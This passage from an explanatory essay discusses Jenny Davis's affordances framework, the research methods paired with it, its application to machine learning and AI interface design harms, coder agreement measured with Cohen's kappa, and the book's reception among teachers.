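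It also joins two tendencies that don't always occur together. In the 2011 post, "privilege" meant mainly belonging to a category that people take for granted, such as the able-bodied, and only secondarily having more resources. Thoughtless design explains how that kind of privilege comes to be built into hospital rooms. It doesn't explain Moses, whom Davis listed under explicit bias, or Uber, whose design Kaiser sees as favouring capital over labour. A company can know whom its product disadvantages and go ahead because it profits. Spending an afternoon in a wheelchair may change what an architect notices, but that kind of exercise would do little about a conflict of interest.

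Longo and Coeckelbergh raise a different objection, that Davis considers only effects an observer can describe. In their view, Moses's bridges enabled some people and constrained others, but also helped to build a world in which segregation was part of a way of life. They think an analyst also has to ask what made such a world possible, including the language in which people drew racial distinctions. Davis does intend to cover more than the individual user, and Kozlowska reports that the mechanisms also operate on relationships, cultural norms and institutions. But "refuse" and "encourage" are much easier to apply to a bus or a button than to the way people come to see one another.

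Kaiser describes a student who looked forward to self-driving cars replacing Uber's drivers. When he asked what would happen to the drivers, she had no answer. He thought Uber's interface had helped lead her to see them as something like robots already. Perhaps it had, but a student who had never used the app might have forgotten the drivers too.

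## Methods, applications and reception

Kaiser relied on a single conversation to infer how Uber's interface had affected his student. A better-supported analysis requires evidence about the design and the people who encounter it. Kozlowska says the framework can serve as a method by itself, but it provides terms for describing findings and no procedure for obtaining them. Chapter 6 of Davis's book therefore pairs the framework with existing methods: critical technocultural discourse analysis, the walkthrough method, app feature analysis, values reflection and adversarial design.

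### What each method adds to the framework

The rent-support form is a convenient test case for all five. It has a payslip link that is easy to miss, a button that works only with a mouse, and a rule about identity papers.

The media scholar André Brock developed *critical technocultural discourse analysis* to study a technology together with what people say about it and through it. The analyst examines the interface and what users write, and interprets both using a critical theory, such as a theory of race. Kozlowska describes the aim as seeing affordances from the standpoint of the designer and of users with different backgrounds, with marginalised groups at the centre. For the rent form, an analyst might compare the office's guidance with an online forum where migrants discuss claiming. Suppose people on the forum warn one another not to bother. Some of them hold papers that the office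 would accept, so the form doesn't refuse them as it refuses Carla, but they have heard about her experience and are discouraged from claiming. Inspecting the page alone would not reveal this group. Davis's terms distinguish them from people in Carla's position, which matters because better publicity could help them but not her. The method misses anyone who gave up without posting about it.

Ben Light, Jean Burgess and Stefanie Duguay developed the *walkthrough method* for studying apps. The analyst goes through an app step by step, from registration through everyday use to closing the account, and also studies its "environment of expected use". Kozlowska takes this to mean the beliefs and habits around users that make the designer's expected uses more or less likely. Light, Burgess and Duguay focused more on how the provider expects people to use the app, makes money from it and polices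 what users do.

The framework lets the analyst record at each step which mechanism is at work and on whom. The last stage is often worth examining, since a service that encourages people to join may discourage them from leaving. The conditions also help correct one weakness of the method, which is that the analyst is only one user. A sighted analyst with a passport would get through the rent form easily. Asking about dexterity and legitimacy prompts the analyst to go through it again using only the keyboard, and again without accepted papers. Perception is harder to imitate because an analyst who has noticed the payslip link can't go back to not knowing about it. Finding Ana's problem therefore requires watching people like her.

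*App feature analysis*, which shares a section of the chapter with the walkthrough method, covers many products in less depth. The analyst lists the features of a group of apps and asks what their makers must have assumed about users and their problems. If forty towns have rent forms and nearly all of them ask for a bank connection, the analyst can learn more about how officials see claimants from that pattern than from any one form. But a table of features marked present or absent repeats the fault Davis and Chouinard found in the affordance literature. Two forms may both accept payslips, one through a large button beside the bank option and the other through a tiny link. With the mechanisms, an analyst can record that the first form allows either route and the second discourages payslips.

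*Values reflection* means working out which values a design contains, including any its designers didn't notice, and comparing them with the values of users and of society. Kozlowska explains that people who rank their values differently may experience the same feature as a benefit or a harm. The housing office presumably wants the bank connection because it is quick and makes fraud harder, while Ana cares more about privacy. The mechanisms connect this disagreement to the design of the page. An office that says it respects privacy would have to acknowledge that it requests bank access from some claimants and, in effect, demands it from Ana. It would still have to decide how to weigh her privacy against fraud prevention.

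*Adversarial design* produces an artifact instead of a description. Carl DiSalvo, whose book of that name appeared earlier in the same MIT Press series as Davis's, used the term for design that provokes political disagreement instead of trying to smooth it over. A designer might build a public display that counts how many people abandon their rent claims at the identity-number box, or a parody of the form that rejects anyone with a passport, so that people who usually get through are refused as Carla was. The designer can use the framework to plan which mechanism to expose or reverse, and for whom.

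Kozlowska lists five themes that Davis finds in all these methods and in her own framework. Analysts should put politics at the centre, give marginal groups a voice, reflect on their own position, expect a technology to have several meanings and outcomes, and treat its material form as important but not decisive. These are commitments more than procedures, so two analysts could share all five and still choose different verbs to describe the same button.

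### Five questions at the end of the book

The last chapter turns to larger subjects. Davis lists five "big questions":

- how to identify and equalise digital inequalities
- how social media affect sociality and psychological well-being
- how information economies affect political life
- how driverless cars will affect urban infrastructures
- how medical technologies afford embodied relations to health

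The book gives each about a page, so these are proposals for using the framework and not completed studies.

Studies of digital inequality, driverless cars, and social media and well-being would make quite different demands on a researcher. The framework's conditions already largely address digital inequality, since it concerns who can use a technology and with what support. An analysis of driverless cars could ask whether a street rebuilt for them would discourage walking, and for whom, but much of it would be a forecast. For social media and well-being, an analyst can describe how an app encourages late-night scrolling among teenagers who know few of its settings. Whether the scrolling makes them unhappy is a separate causal question, which requires experiments or studies that follow people over time.

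### Davis on machine learning

Davis herself then applied the framework to machine learning, where a system's behaviour comes from patterns in data as well as from rules that people write. In 2022 she gave an invited talk, *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major meeting in the field. In the talk, she critically analysed one system and then imagined how it could be remade. In June 2023 she presented a refereed paper with the same title at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Chicago. The paper used three cases, from work, policing and housing justice.

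The paper addresses what Davis calls a "principles-to-practice gap", in which organisations adopt careful ethical codes but the commitments fade before anyone applies them. She thinks the framework can bridge this gap by replacing general claims with specific details about a system in its setting, so people can see how a technical choice takes effect and for whom. She had similarly suggested to Laddapong that developers and regulators could identify the groups to whom a system refuses the social goods it is meant to encourage. She also sympathised with developers, acknowledging how hard it is to build something new and imagine all its effects.

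An invented example from housing shows how a principle might be turned into specific changes. A letting agency buys software that scores prospective tenants from court records and shows the landlord a red or green light. Its maker has promised fairness. In Davis's vocabulary, the red light discourages the landlord from accepting an applicant, since he can overrule it. If landlords almost never do, the software and the landlord together refuse the applicant a home. Tenants who won cases brought by their landlords may fare especially badly if the software counts the case but ignores the result. To act on its promise of fairness, the maker could drop cases that tenants won, show the landlord reasons instead of a light, and let applicants correct their records before anyone sees a score.

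The conditions also fit this example imperfectly, because Davis and Chouinard wrote them with a user in mind and the applicant never uses the software. She may understand how it works and be good with computers, but neither helps if she has nothing to operate. Perception and dexterity apply to the landlord. For the applicant, nearly everything depends on legitimacy, such as whether the law entitles her to see the score and challenge it. Machine learning is often used to sort people who never use it themselves, so an analyst in this field has to decide at the start whose conditions to describe.

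If the maker keeps the red light because it sells, a precise description won't change that, but a regulator or a tenants' union could cite the description.

### Harmful designs in AI interfaces

Lujain Ibrahim, Luc Rocher and Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute applied the framework in their 2024 paper, *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*. They thought that people who assess the risks of AI pay too little attention to the interface through which most users use a system. To review existing research, they searched a large computing database for work published between January 2000 and February 2024. They kept 17 of the 295 results after screening and added 10 articles from other sources. Of these 27 articles, 12 concerned recommendation systems and seven concerned conversational systems such as chatbots.

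They extracted three things from each article: what a design feature looks like, how it works on the user, and what outcome follows. They used Davis's six verbs to categorize how features work on users, so they applied her framework to other people's findings rather than only citing it. The three-part scheme also keeps affordances separate from features and outcomes, as Davis recommends.

Their definition is less faithful to Davis. They first define an affordance as the properties of a system that communicate possible actions to users, then quote the view that affordances mediate between features and outcomes. In their example, a button's affordance is the suggestion that it can be clicked, which Norman would now call a signifier. The difference matters for harmful designs, since some work because they communicate nothing to users.

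One of the studies they reviewed, by Zhang and colleagues, found such a case in ChatGPT. At the time, users who didn't want their conversations used to train future models had to give up their chat history or find an opt-out request hidden in an FAQ page. None of the participants found it. On Davis's account, ChatGPT discouraged people who knew about the request from keeping both their history and their privacy, and refused to let people who didn't know about it keep both. A list of the available settings would not have shown this, because the option existed.

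Other findings fit Davis's six verbs less neatly. Alberts and Van Kleek described phone notifications from social agents that nag people into interacting with them. Each notification is a request, since the owner can ignore it and carry on using the phone, but "request" seems too mild when it is repeated dozens of times. The verbs don't account for repetition, so an analyst would need to record how often a request comes as well as how strong it is.

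The review also covers designs that make a system seem human. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that an AI system's motives were good, evil or neutral, and found that this changed how people understood and interacted with it, even when the model stayed the same. Claims about encouragement need to be tested with this kind of comparison.

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia arranged their findings under four themes rather than the six verbs: familiar manipulative designs, human-like features, explanations and transparency, and designs that remove friction. They then used a model of their own, based on control theory, the engineering theory of dynamic systems, to capture feedback. When someone watches a recommended video, the choice becomes data that changes the next recommendation, and the interface shapes both what the person sees and how they can respond. The six verbs describe what a feature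 does to someone at a given moment. If the system adapts, the analyst has to repeat the analysis later, and the result may differ even if no designer has changed the page.

They also differ from Davis on responsibility. They count a design as harmful if it has harmful effects, whatever its designers intended, partly because intentions are hard to discern. This is sensible for a review of harms, and an analyst can still follow Davis in deciding who should be held responsible for them.

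More recently, Koutamanis (2025) and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) have disagreed with Davis's theory rather than using it to code a set of designs.

### Would two analysts choose the same verb?

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia describe their coding but do not report a figure for agreement between coders. Davis accepts that the boundaries between mechanisms are porous, so some disagreement is to be expected, but a researcher who counts "requests" and "demands" across 27 articles needs to know how much the coders disagreed.

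Social scientists have a routine way of measuring it. Two people code the same items separately, and the researcher corrects their rate of agreement for luck, often with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two analysts agree on 70 of 100 features and chance would produce agreement on 25, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

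In such a test, two coders who agree about everything the rent form does could still choose different verbs, because every demand is also a refusal, and this would lower kappa. The researcher would have to tell both coders which person and which action to consider before they chose a verb. Coders should probably also get descriptions of the user's knowledge, skill and standing, since otherwise each may imagine a different user. If kappa were still low, that would suggest that the categories are unclear. If the disagreements were mostly between "request" and "encourage", an analyst could merge those two and lose little detail.

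### Readers and teachers

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find, but the publisher's page carries two endorsements. Gina Neff, who had proposed "imagined affordance" with Peter Nagy, calls the book "nothing short of magical" and predicts that it will have a field-defining impact. Nathan Jurgenson, who had commented on the first version of the mechanisms in 2015, calls it a clarifying survey and praises its attention to mundane things. Both endorsers knew the subject, but publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these are weak evidence of how the field received the book.

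Kozlowska's sympathetic summary, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in March 2021, is written for people who build AI. She finds the book accessible and succinct, and thinks the framework suits AI particularly well because people can use and interpret one system in many ways, its outputs change as it takes in new data, and even experts struggle to explain them. She tells developers who are in a hurry that the framework can save time overall by streamlining planning and evaluation, and that products designed for inclusion will attract more users and strengthen a company's brand.

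That may be the best way to get a busy team to listen, but it makes the politics seem easier than Davis does. Some changes would cost a company money, or help people who will never be its customers, like the tenant the screening software rejects. Kozlowska also appeals to a moral duty, which is the only argument left in those cases.

Davis promoted the book as a teaching text from the day it came out. In *New Book on Affordances (out today!!)*, Davis (2020) asked fellow internet researchers on a mailing list to consider it for their courses and offered to join classes by video to answer questions. Davis later told the list about a five-minute explanatory video, which MIT Press posted on its website with a free copy of the introduction.

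Cyborgology's *Thinking About Affordances in Design Education* (2020) is a transcript of Kaiser's remarks on teaching with the book, from a panel with Davis that a group of design educators hosted that December. He complained that design classes tend to concentrate on an individual "user" and an individual "designer" and leave out the economic system around them. Many design programmes have no separate course on technology and society, so he wanted to bring the subject into the studio. He advised teachers to listen for students' passing remarks about "users" or "people" and start from there. He thought teachers needn't assign every chapter if they absorbed the book well enough to use it in conversations and critiques.

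Kaiser also described a cycle that isn't obvious from the framework alone. Technologies steer people toward certain actions, those actions shape people's ideas of who they are and what they should do, and those ideas become part of the conditions under which the next technology works. For example, a rider who has come to see drivers as interchangeable may not question an app that treats them that way. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia later described a loop that runs through data rather than people's beliefs.

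Kaiser's remarks were partly hopes, since he said he looked forward to trying the book's complementary methods in his classes. Neither his remarks nor Kozlowska's summary compares work done with the framework to work done without it, so her claims about saved time and better products are predictions. A design school could run a simple test by giving student teams the same brief, perhaps the rent form, and teaching half of them the framework and the other half an ordinary accessibility checklist. People like Ana, Ben and Carla would then try the designs without knowing which team had made them. The checklist might work just as well for Ben, whose trouble is with a button. The framework should help Carla more than the checklist would, if it leads a team to question the office's rule about papers before anyone draws the page.
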